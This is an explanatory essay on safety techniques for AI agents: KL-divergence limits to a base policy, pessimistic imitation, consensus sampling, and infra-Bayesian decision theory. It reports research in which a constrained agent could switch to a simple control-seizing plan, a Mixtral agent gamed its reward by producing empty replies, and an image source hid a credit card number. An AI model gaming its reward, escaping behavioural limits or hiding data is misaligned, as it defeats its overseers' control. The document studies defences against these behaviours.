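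The search in step 1 seems to be the part of the argument that applies least to real systems. A plan for seizing control might be extremely intricate, but "search for a policy worth more than v" is a short program. Program length doesn't depend on running time, so the ideal imitator assigns non-negligible probability to operators suddenly carrying out an astronomically long search. A neural network can't run such a search while predicting the next word, and would probably give the resulting plan much less probability. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their imitator is unrealistic, but reply that it represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure is a reason to be wary as real systems become more careful.

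### Why more data hardly helps

The number of human actions in the training data doesn't appear in the bound. More data can help only by including the simpler events, so that the events yet to occur have larger K(E). Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Their proof uses the fact that reaching step T is always a new event, whose complexity is about that of the number T. After a million steps of data, the agent will soon reach step 2²⁰ (1,048,576), and after a trillion, it will soon reach step 2⁴⁰. Writing 40 instead of 20 takes only a bit or two more, so a million times as much data barely increases the complexity of the switch.

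The agent can also wait for a simple new event before departing from the base policy. Imitating that policy uses none of its budget, so the whole budget is still available when the event occurs. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

A budget tight enough to prevent the switch would also prevent much of the useful work the agent is for. Suppose the agent improves on the operators in 1,000 decisions, using 0.1 nats each time. This requires a budget of 100 nats, which would also allow the switch at 50 gigawatts, because a simple change of behavior uses its 13.9 nats only once.

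### The teacher who stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a language model, Mixtral-8x7B. An agent with Mixtral as its base policy played a teacher talking to a student, and the unmodified Mixtral base model played the student. A second model rated how positive each of the student's replies was, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received the rating as its reward. Each episode ended after 256 tokens.

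The researchers first tried the usual penalty for each token, but couldn't find a setting that worked. Either the agent found a strategy with so much reward that the penalty became negligible, or the penalty was so heavy that the agent learned nothing. So they built a network that could not exceed a set limit on total divergence per episode, and gradually raised the limit to 10 or 20 nats during training.

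They trained three agents with a budget of 20 and four with a budget of 10. They discarded one of the four as insufficiently optimized because it earned much less reward than the others. The results therefore describe agents that succeeded at earning reward.

These agents drifted into empty replies. If the teacher says nothing, the student tends to say nothing back, and an empty reply scores a neutral 0.5. Empty replies also use few tokens, so more of them fit into an episode. For example, six replies that score 0.9 each total 5.4, while 24 empty ones total 12.

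The budget-20 agents used much of their budget early to establish the silence, and continuing it then took little more. They also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns. The budget-10 agents didn't have enough budget for that and produced empty replies less reliably.

GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts without knowing the reward:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
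|---|---|---|
| Base model against budget 20 | Base, 88.7% to 11.3% | Base, 96.0% to 4.0% |
| Base model against budget 10 | Base, 84.7% to 15.3% | Base, 71.0% to 29.0% |
| Budget 10 against budget 20 | Budget 10, 82.3% to 17.7% | Budget 10, 85.7% to 14.3% |

Cohen and colleagues also retrained agents on episodes twice as long, with the same total budget. This halved the average divergence per token, but the share of empty replies stayed about the same at budget 10 and rose at budget 20. They therefore advise developers to track total divergence.

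A budget of 10 nats allows an agent to adopt a behavior that the base model shows about once in 22,000 episodes. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations consists of a teacher repeatedly saying nothing. If they are right, the agent's behavior was further from human behavior than from the base model's imitation of it, as the theory predicts, but they didn't measure this.

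They also say they haven't verified one step of their argument, that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple. Silence was probably optimal, but that isn't why it was simple. They considered both Mixtral and their training too weak to test the theorem directly. The experiment also didn't compare familiar conversations with unfamiliar ones, so it supports the claim about simplicity better than the claim about novelty.

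The forum post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* is more hopeful about the method, suggesting that limiting changes in behavior may be one reason language models produce fewer bizarre solutions than the game-playing systems of the 2010s. However, several of the algorithms it lists limit only how far each update moves from the previous policy, and many small steps can add up. A reply to the post argues that the penalty mostly keeps sentences natural and does little to restrain long-term plans, so a model could still write fluent paragraphs that conclude it should cheat.

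### An imitator that asks

Cohen and colleagues would keep the penalty and replace the imitator. Their candidate is the imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). It keeps the hypotheses about a demonstrator that have the highest posterior weight, using the same rule as Bengio and colleagues' guardrail. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

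Suppose it keeps three hypotheses about what operators do above 50 gigawatts:

| Action | A (weight 0.6) | B (weight 0.3) | C (weight 0.1) | Ordinary Bayesian average | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep thresholds and wait | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.59 | 0.2 |
| Cut demand | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.3 |
| Loosen thresholds | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Ask an operator | – | – | – | – | 0.5 |

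An agent kept close to the ordinary average could always loosen the thresholds for a penalty of 3 nats. If it were kept close to the pessimistic imitator instead, the penalty would be infinite. The imitator never gives an action more probability than the operators do, as long as the true description of the operators is among the hypotheses it keeps. In that case, an agent within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the operators.

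Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that requests for help become rare, in the sense that the cubes of the request probabilities have a finite expected sum. They tested the imitator on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator considered 3¹² possible descriptions of her habits. Over 32,768 steps, about three-eighths of which called for a recommendation, it asked her for help about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs. If all the descriptions started with equal weight, the proven limit on the sum of cubes was around 10⁵⁰. The imitator did far better than this limit, but the true description was certain to be among those it considered.

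No practical version existed in 2024. The calculation over all programs is intractable, and standard language models learn something closer to the ordinary average. Cohen and colleagues suggest an ensemble of models as a possible first step, but hesitate to endorse it where a catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the plausible hypotheses. That condition matters because reward-model ensembles that share pretraining tend to share errors.

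### Looking for agreement between models

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, present an algorithm with a similar idea that developers can run on existing models. It takes several models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. It draws an answer from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities for that answer) ÷ (average of all the probabilities)

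If the algorithm accepts nothing in R rounds, it abstains. The chance of an unsafe answer is therefore at most R times the average chance for the s safest models. With s = 1, the formula uses only the lowest probability, as the pessimistic imitator does.

In one test, one of three image sources secretly encoded a credit card number in its pictures. Choosing a source at random would have returned such a picture a third of the time. The algorithm returned no such pictures for 30 prompts, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. The other two sources were the same model, so they assigned each picture the same probability. Kalai and colleagues warn that different harmless models may overlap very little, especially on long answers, in which case the algorithm mostly abstains.

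It also protects only against a minority of bad models, whereas the weakness in Theorem 1 could affect every model trained on human text.

Ebtekar and Cohen's agent usually maximizes reward but hands control to a mentor in novel situations. Their result is close to the pessimistic imitator's, but they reach it differently. If short programs describe the mentors, then "an action no mentor would take" is a simple event, and a large enough imagined penalty keeps the agent from ever causing it. But describing a person takes a long program. If it took a billion bits, the required penalty would have about 300 million digits. Their agent is also uncomputable, they have not tested it in experiments, and they warn that it might build a successor without the same restraints.

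### Doing what people couldn't

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a LessWrong thread about the 2024 paper, one reader objects that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. Another answers that if a reward can be extrapolated to a new situation, normal behavior probably can be too. The reply is that rewards may extend further, because people can recognize a won chess game or a cure for malaria even when they would never have taken the steps that led to it.

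Cohen and colleagues accept part of this objection. They present their approach as a route to "decently-superhuman" performance, not the best possible. An agent can beat any single person by consistently choosing the best of the things people might do. That may be enough to win at chess, since a strong move is usually one that some player would at least consider. But a cure for malaria might depend on an experiment that nobody would think of trying. The pessimistic imitator would leave the decision to run it to a person, who may have no idea that it is worth running.

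## Replacing one prior with a set: credal sets and infra-Bayesian agents

The pessimistic imitator works from a set of probabilities instead of their average. Philosophers and statisticians have studied such sets for decades and often introduce them with bets that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) sets up the bets with two urns. Urn I holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Urn II also holds 100 balls, but the player doesn't know how many are red. The player can buy tickets that each pay $100 if a ball drawn from a particular urn is a particular color. Most people would pay the same for red as for black on either urn, but they would pay less for a ticket on urn II than for one on urn I.

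No single probability for each urn explains those prices. If the ball from urn II is red with probability q, a red ticket is worth 100q dollars and a black one 100(1 − q), so the pair is worth $100. A player who would pay $50 for each ticket on urn I and $30 for each ticket on urn II values the first pair at $100 but the second at only $60, which is impossible under any prior for urn II. A prior that treats the colors alike sets q to 0.5, the same probability as for urn I, even though the player knows what is in one urn and not what is in the other.

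### Credal sets and lower expectation

A credal set is a closed, convex set of probability distributions. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, credit Isaac Levi with the term and Peter Walley with a general theory built around such sets. They also cite Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, who showed in 1989 that natural axioms about preferences lead to the usual decision rule. With K for the credal set and r(a) for the reward of option a:

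- the lower expectation of a is the minimum, over μ in K, of E_μ[r(a)]
- maximin chooses the option with the highest lower expectation

If the player allows any probability of red between 0.3 and 0.7 for urn II, the lower expectation of each ticket is $30. For urn I, the set contains only 0.5, so each ticket is worth $50. The rule reproduces the prices that a single prior couldn't explain.

Requiring a credal set to be convex doesn't change any option's worst-case value, because a mixture of two distributions always gives an option a value between the values the two give it. But unlike with ordinary expectations, the lower expectation of a sum can be greater than the sum of the lower expectations. The two tickets on urn II are worth $30 each, yet together they pay $100 for certain. A player who tosses a fair coin to decide which color to buy wins half the time whatever the urn holds, so the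 random choice is worth $50. Kosoy notes that randomizing can help under a credal set, whereas under a single prior some fixed choice is always at least as good.

The mathematics is the same as for a game against an opponent who fills the urn. In Kosoy's account, the opponent is imaginary and represents the player's aversion to uncertainty that nobody can quantify. Economists call such uncertainty Knightian, after Frank Knight.

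### The lava bet with an interval

In the lava bet, crossing is worth 2 − 10p and going round is worth 0. A credal set replaces p with a range:

| Range for p | Lower expectation of crossing | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 only | +1 | Cross |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | +0.5 | Cross |
| 0.05 to 0.3 | −1 | Go round |
| 0 to 1 | −8 | Go round |

A range of one point gives ordinary expected reward, and the range from 0 to 1 gives maximin over the possible rewards. In between, only the upper end of the range matters, and the robot's choice changes when that end passes 0.2. Somebody still has to make a choice by hand, but now they choose the upper end of a range instead of a single p. Training on grass and dirt doesn't move the upper end, because it doesn't change any p in the range.

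A range is still easier to give honestly than a number. In *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, Clifton makes fun of a forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 0.50496847, and argues that most people already reject that much precision in many real cases, so the remaining question is how imprecise a belief should be. One objection is that an upper edge of 0.3 is just as precise as a probability of 0.3. This matters less than it seems in the lava bet, since the robot does the same thing for any upper edge above 0.2. But a designer who never thought about lava doesn't know that the robot's choice changes at 0.2, and a slightly more valuable shortcut would move that threshold.

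The lower edge matters too if the robot uses minimax regret. With a range from 0.05 to 0.3, crossing falls at most 1 short of the better option, when p is 0.3, while going round falls up to 1.5 short, when p is 0.05. The robot would therefore cross, although under maximin it would go round with the same beliefs.

### Sets that never learn, and learning that widens a set

An agent whose set includes every prior never learns anything, so admitting every prior is not a way to avoid choosing the edges. Suppose the player draws 98 balls from urn II, putting each one back, and 49 are red. One prior in the set gives so much weight to a nearly all-black urn that the chance of red on the next draw is still 1%. Another gives so much weight to a nearly all-red urn that the chance is still 99%. More draws like these would move both estimates toward 50%, but however many draws the player makes, the set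 includes other priors that still give 1% and 99%.

Walley's remedy, in a 1996 paper about drawing marbles from a bag, was to limit how stubborn the priors can be. Each counts as s imaginary draws. After n real draws, r of them red, the probability of red lies between

r / (n + s) and (r + s) / (n + s)

With s = 2, the range is 0 to 1 before the first draw and 0.49 to 0.51 after the 98 draws, which works well for urns. But no amount of training on other ground raises n above 0 for lava, so the range for lava stays at 0 to 1.

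Learning can also make a range wider. Suppose someone draws a ball from urn II, tosses a fair coin, and reports only whether the two "match", meaning heads with red or tails with black. Before the report, a $100 ticket on heads is worth $50. After a match, the coin shows heads exactly when the ball is red, so the probability of heads is anything from 0.3 to 0.7, and the ticket is worth $30. After a mismatch, the coin shows heads exactly when the ball is black, and the ticket is again worth $30. The player knows in advance that either report will lower the ticket's value by $20, and would pay not to hear it.

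Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman studied this effect, called dilation, in the 1990s. Some defenders of imprecise probability accept it because the report ties a coin with known odds to an urn with unknown ones. Dilation does seem to describe the beliefs fairly, but that doesn't make it sensible to pay to avoid hearing the report.

### Elga's two bets

Adam Elga argued in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) that there is no good decision rule for imprecise probabilities. Suppose someone offers the player two bets, one right after the other. The first loses $10 if the ball from urn II is red and wins $15 if it is black. The second wins $15 on red and loses $10 on black. Taking both earns $5 for certain, so anyone who knows that both are coming should take at least one. But if the probability of red ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, each bet has a lower expectation of 0.3 × 15 − 0.7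 × 10 = −$2.50, so a player who judges them one at a time turns both down.

A natural reply is that the player should judge whole plans, since taking both bets yields $5 in every case and beats refusing both. Elga objects that advice about the second bet would then depend on the past. Two people could face the same bet with the same prospects, and one should decline it while the other should not, only because of an earlier offer.

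The objection identifies a drawback of planning, but it seems tolerable for a machine, since designers who have checked a plan would presumably want the machine to carry it out. The blog essay *Should you go with your best guess?* raises a more practical worry. If people's estimates of how their actions affect the distant future ought to be severely imprecise, they may have no idea whether those actions help or harm. Maximin would still select an action for a robot in such a case, but the choice would depend mainly on the extremes of a very wide range.

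### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

Infra-Bayesianism applies credal sets, and a generalization of them, to agents that learn by acting. Vanessa Kosoy and the pseudonymous Diffractor began setting it out in 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. They start from the fact that the world contains the agent, along with people and other machines that may be more complicated than it is. No hypothesis the agent can compute will describe such a world completely, so a Bayesian agent's prior gives the truth probability zero.

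Their remedy is to use hypotheses that describe only some features of the world and leave the rest open. Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, gives the example of predicting a car's movements without relying on any assumption about the driver. A parked car may stay where it is or pull away, but its acceleration is limited even with the pedal to the floor. A hypothesis that states only this limit gives a set of permitted outcomes without assigning probabilities within the set, so it can be exactly true even though nobody has a model of the driver.

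In the same paper, a learner predicts sets of outcomes. It makes a mistake if its set omits the actual outcome or includes an outcome that the true hypothesis rules out. Kosoy proves that, up to logarithmic factors, the worst-case number of mistakes over N predictions either stays bounded, grows like √N or grows like N, depending on the class of hypotheses.

This helps with the excluded rewards and missing features that made Rob fail. Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* describes agents that merge detailed states into coarser ones and assign each action a set of possible results instead of one probability distribution. A robot could treat everything that looks like dirt as one coarse state and allow that some of it may be lava. Its description would then be true, but the robot would also be wary of real dirt.

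An infra-Bayesian agent can hold several hypotheses at once. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to combine them. A classical mixture takes a weighted average of the hypotheses' lower expectations. A Knightian mixture has no weights and uses the worst case across all the hypotheses.

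If the robot combines hypotheses in a classical mixture, its decision depends on a single prior again. Suppose it gives weight w to a hypothesis that leaves open how likely unknown ground is to be harmful, and weight 1 − w to one under which the ground is harmless. Crossing has a lower expectation of −8 under the first hypothesis and +2 under the second, so the mixture values it at 2 − 10w. The robot crosses if w is below 0.2, just as it did when p was below 0.2.

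Adding a hypothesis of complete ignorance, under which anything may happen wherever the robot goes, does not make the robot more cautious, because the worst case is the same for crossing as for going round, say −100. In a classical mixture, the hypothesis lowers the value of both options by the same amount, so the choice does not change. In a Knightian mixture, it gives both options a value of −100, so the robot has no reason to prefer either.

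### Why the measures carry a constant

Suppose an agent's set contains one distribution that gave an observation a probability of 0.5 and another that gave it 0.01. If the agent applied Bayes' rule to each separately and kept both as equals, it would discard the evidence that favored the first by 50 to one. Diffractor and Vanessa therefore don't rescale the distributions after an observation, so the first has a total weight of 0.5 and the second 0.01.

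Weights alone make the worst case misleading, since a hypothesis that has shrunk to 0.01 contributes hardly any reward and is likely to look like the worst one. The agent also has to keep track of the reward that each hypothesis promised in the cases that didn't happen. Aryal and colleagues write the resulting object, called an affine measure or a-measure, as a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ its weight and b the constant. It values a reward function f at

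λ E_μ[f] + b

When the agent makes an observation L, it keeps the part of μ that agrees with L and moves the expected reward of the rest into the constant:

(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λ μ((1 − L) f))

A final step rescales the whole set. If the set contains only one a-measure, the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule.

Diffractor and Vanessa explain the constant with a game. An agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In a world called Copy, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In another world, called Reverse Heads, it earns 0.5 on tails whatever it says, and on heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent doesn't assign probabilities to the two worlds.

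Before the toss, the best plan is always to say "tails", which earns 0.5 on average in Copy and 0.75 in Reverse Heads. Naming the side that came up would earn 1 in Copy but only 0.25 in Reverse Heads. Now the coin lands heads:

| Answer | Copy | Reverse Heads | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads", no constant | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Tails", no constant | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "Heads", with constant | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
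| "Tails", with constant | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

The constant ensures that the agent says "tails", as it intended. Without it, the agent would see no difference between the answers and might abandon its plan. The constants, 0.5 and 0.25, are the rewards the plan would have brought in each world if the coin had landed tails, multiplied by the probability of tails.

Keeping the constant also deals with dilation. Suppose a ticket on heads costs $40. Buying it regardless of the report gains $10 on average for any mixture of balls in the urn. After hearing "match", a player who updates each distribution separately values the ticket at $30 and refuses it. A player who keeps the constant compares +$10 for buying with −$5 for refusing now, and buys the ticket.

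With the constant, an agent's choice after a coin lands heads can depend on what would have happened on tails. This may seem odd, and Elga's complaint about earlier offers applies more strongly here because the events on tails never took place. But an agent without the constant can regret its own predictable behavior, and a designer who approved its plan can't be sure the agent will follow it.

The constant also depends on f. The agent can't update without knowing how much reward it would have earned in the cases that didn't happen.

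### Regret when the hypothesis leaves things open

An agent with incomplete hypotheses can't expect to do as well as one that knows everything. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, therefore use a more modest standard. Write V(M) for the best average reward that any action can guarantee if hypothesis M is true and the world does its worst within M. Over T rounds, the agent's regret is

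T × V(M) − (total expected reward)

taken for the least favorable behavior that M permits. The world may change from round to round and react to what the agent did earlier.

Several hypotheses can be true at once, and an agent with low regret against all of them does about as well as the most favorable true hypothesis guarantees. Suppose the robot has to pass the same kind of ground every day. "Anything may happen there" is true, but it guarantees no more reward than going round would give. If "crossing does harm at most one time in ten" is also true and on the robot's list, the robot must eventually average a reward of about 1 a day, because under that hypothesis crossing yields an average of at least 2 − 10 × 0.1 = 1.

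Appel and Kosoy's algorithm chooses a probability distribution over actions that balances reward against information. If the agent could get much more reward under some hypothesis than its current distribution yields, that distribution should also produce observations that distinguish the hypothesis from the agent's current beliefs. A separate procedure, modeled on a prediction market, generates those beliefs.

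For an agent that plays T episodes of H steps each, in a world with S states and A actions, they prove a regret bound of about H√(S³AT), leaving out constants and logarithms. The best earlier bound was about H² × (SAT²)^(1/3). With ten steps, ten states, four actions and a million episodes, the new bound is 0.63 per episode and the earlier one is 3.4. But the new bound grows faster with the number of states, so with 100 states it is smaller only after roughly 400 million episodes. For linear hypotheses, the bound grows as about √T, and in proportion to the dimension of the class instead of its square.

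These bounds concern how much experience an agent needs. Appel and Kosoy didn't try to make the calculation fast, and their algorithm isn't efficient.

### The cost of computing an answer

In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak found a case where the calculation is feasible. They studied a bandit problem, in which a learner chooses one of many options (arms) each round and nothing physical carries over to the next. Kosoy's thesis had illustrated such problems with a city's traffic lights. Each day an algorithm sets how long the lights stay red or green. It can learn how many trips residents make to the beach and the cinema combined, but not how many they will make to each on a given day.

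In the feasible case, the arms and the outcomes each fill a ball, and a hypothesis is a set of linear equations that limits which average outcomes can follow each arm. The learner works like this:

1. It keeps an ellipsoid that covers the combinations of arm and average outcome it has found to be possible.
2. It scores each arm by the worst outcome, adding a penalty to outcomes far outside the ellipsoid so that they count less.
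3. It plays the best-scoring arm repeatedly and tracks the average outcome.
4. When that average has strayed far enough outside, it enlarges the ellipsoid and chooses again.

Each enlargement at least doubles a measure of the ellipsoid's size, so the learner needs only about log T enlargements. Its regret grows like √T, and it runs in polynomial time. A simpler version with fixed-length blocks has a regret of about T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the simpler version's regret is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for the better one. The model GPT-6 Astra found the improvement, working from the researchers' notes.

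Small changes make the problem NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method can solve it unless P equals NP. This happens if the outcomes fill a simplex (the shape made by all lists of probabilities for a fixed number of results) or the arms fill a general polytope. Often the hard part is finding the best arm, even when the hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case in which finding the best arm is easy but learning is still hard.

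For a robot near lava, how the learner explores matters more than how fast it learns. The learner judges each hypothesis by its worst case but is optimistic about which hypothesis is true. It discounts outcomes unlike those it has seen, and the simpler version plays any arm for which it has found no possible outcome yet. This is an efficient way to learn about traffic lights, but in Lavaland it would send Rob onto the lava to learn what happens there.

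The bounds don't rule this out either, because a regret of 1,000 over a million rounds could consist of 1,000 complete failures. In a bandit problem, the learner can still play the next round even after a complete failure.

### Bandits with a trap

In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues reported what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It stores only the corner points of its set of a-measures, because the other points can't affect the worst case. They first tested it with a single a-measure on ordinary two-armed bandits, where it made exactly the same choices as a Bayesian agent.

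Aryal and colleagues then tested a bandit whose odds change every round in an unknown way. The first arm pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. At worst it falls 0.3 per round short of the better arm, whereas an agent that always plays the first arm could fall 0.5 short. The Bayesian agents that did badly had priors concentrated on a single corner of the possible range. As Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, an agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm. The infra-Bayesian agent would stay with that arm even if the first one paid better for many rounds, because its hypothesis doesn't connect past rounds to future ones.

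Another test used Newcomb's problem, in which the agent can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box that holds $1. Beforehand, a predictor puts $10 in the closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking one box earns 10α on average and taking both earns 11 − 10α, so taking one is better when α is above 0.55. The agent chose correctly throughout. It had complete information about the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so this tested its decision rule and not its ability to learn.

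The experiment closest to the lava bet had two arms that pay 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, in an unknown order. In a risky world, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of costing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent used ordinary probabilities for which arm pays more and none for whether the world was risky. The Bayesian agents in the table always chose the arm with the highest expected reward:

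| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, and exactly as well as one with the right prior. Thompson sampling, which acts on a hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior, hardly helped the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior, which still had a catastrophe rate of 64.5%.

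The figures are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of catastrophe each time the agent pulls the trapped arm. Each such pull lowers expected reward by 9.6, so the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulled that arm once in a risky world. When nearly all worlds were safe, its median regret was 39.6, which matches pulling the worse arm 99 times and losing 0.4 each time, so it gave up almost all the extra reward available from the better arm.

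On the same assumptions, a Bayesian agent that knows which arm gives more reward will avoid it once the probability of a risky world exceeds 4%, because 0.7 − 10 × 0.04 = 0.3. The experiment therefore compared the infra-Bayesian agent with Bayesian agents whose priors were on either side of 4%. A designer who thinks the true share of risky worlds might well be above 4% could get the same caution from an ordinary prior, and one who is sure it is below 4% wouldn't want the caution. The set is most useful to a designer who can't say whether the share is above or below 4%.

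Aryal and colleagues list further limits. The agent handles only a finite number of outcomes, a small number of hypotheses, and problems in which the state does not change. Its regret still grows in proportion to time. Work to extend it to decisions with several steps is in progress.

### When the reward is unknown too

Nearly all of this work deals with uncertainty about the environment and takes the reward as given. Kosoy's thesis assumes that the agent knows what each decision earns in each state, and both later papers on regret give the learner the reward function. Rob was in almost the opposite position, because it could predict that a route would cross lava but didn't know what Alice thought of lava.

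Regan and Boutilier studied that case, with a known environment and an imprecise reward. Their agent starts with bounds on the rewards, computes the policy with the lowest maximum regret, and asks the user whether a particular reward is above some value. It chooses questions that should reduce the maximum regret and can stop once it is small enough. In the lava bet, if the penalty for lava is between 0 and 10, the agent could ask whether it is more than 2. Either answer brings the maximum regret to zero, so nobody has to work out the exact penalty.

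Their set of reward functions is a simple kind of credal set that allows every probability distribution over the feasible rewards. Aryal and colleagues note that related work on robust planning also uses sets of reward functions. The mathematics therefore allows an infra-Bayesian agent to be unsure about its reward, but the designers would have to supply several things that the present theory assumes are given.

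Applying maximin to several candidate reward functions would require a common scale, because the choice depends on where each function has its zero. The designers must therefore choose a reference point or use regret.

They would also have to rewrite the update, because the constant b records the reward from cases that didn't happen, which differs for each candidate reward. One solution is to treat Alice's verdict as part of the outcome, so that a hypothesis describes both what the world does and how she would judge it. The reward is then a known function again, which returns the verdict. A hypothesis could specify that she minds grass more than dirt without specifying how she feels about lava. Such a hypothesis can be true even if no complete reward function on the robot's list is correct, which is an advantage over inverse reward design.

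But the regret bounds assume that the learner sees the outcome of every round. Alice would have to give her verdict each time, and the robot would have to have no way to influence it. With lava, the robot would get her verdict only after driving in, unless it could ask beforehand.

Whether the robot asks depends on the width of the set. If it learns the truth about the ground first and then does the right thing, it earns 2(1 − p) on average. With p between 0.05 and 0.3, the lower expectation of asking is 1.4, against 0 for going round, so the robot would give up as much as 1.4 in reward for an answer. With p anywhere from 0 to 1, the lower expectation of asking is 0, because in the worst case the ground is certainly harmful and the answer changes nothing. A maximin robot that knows nothing about lava would therefore go round without asking, however little reward it had to give up for an answer.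 Under minimax regret, it would ask as long as it had to give up less than 2.
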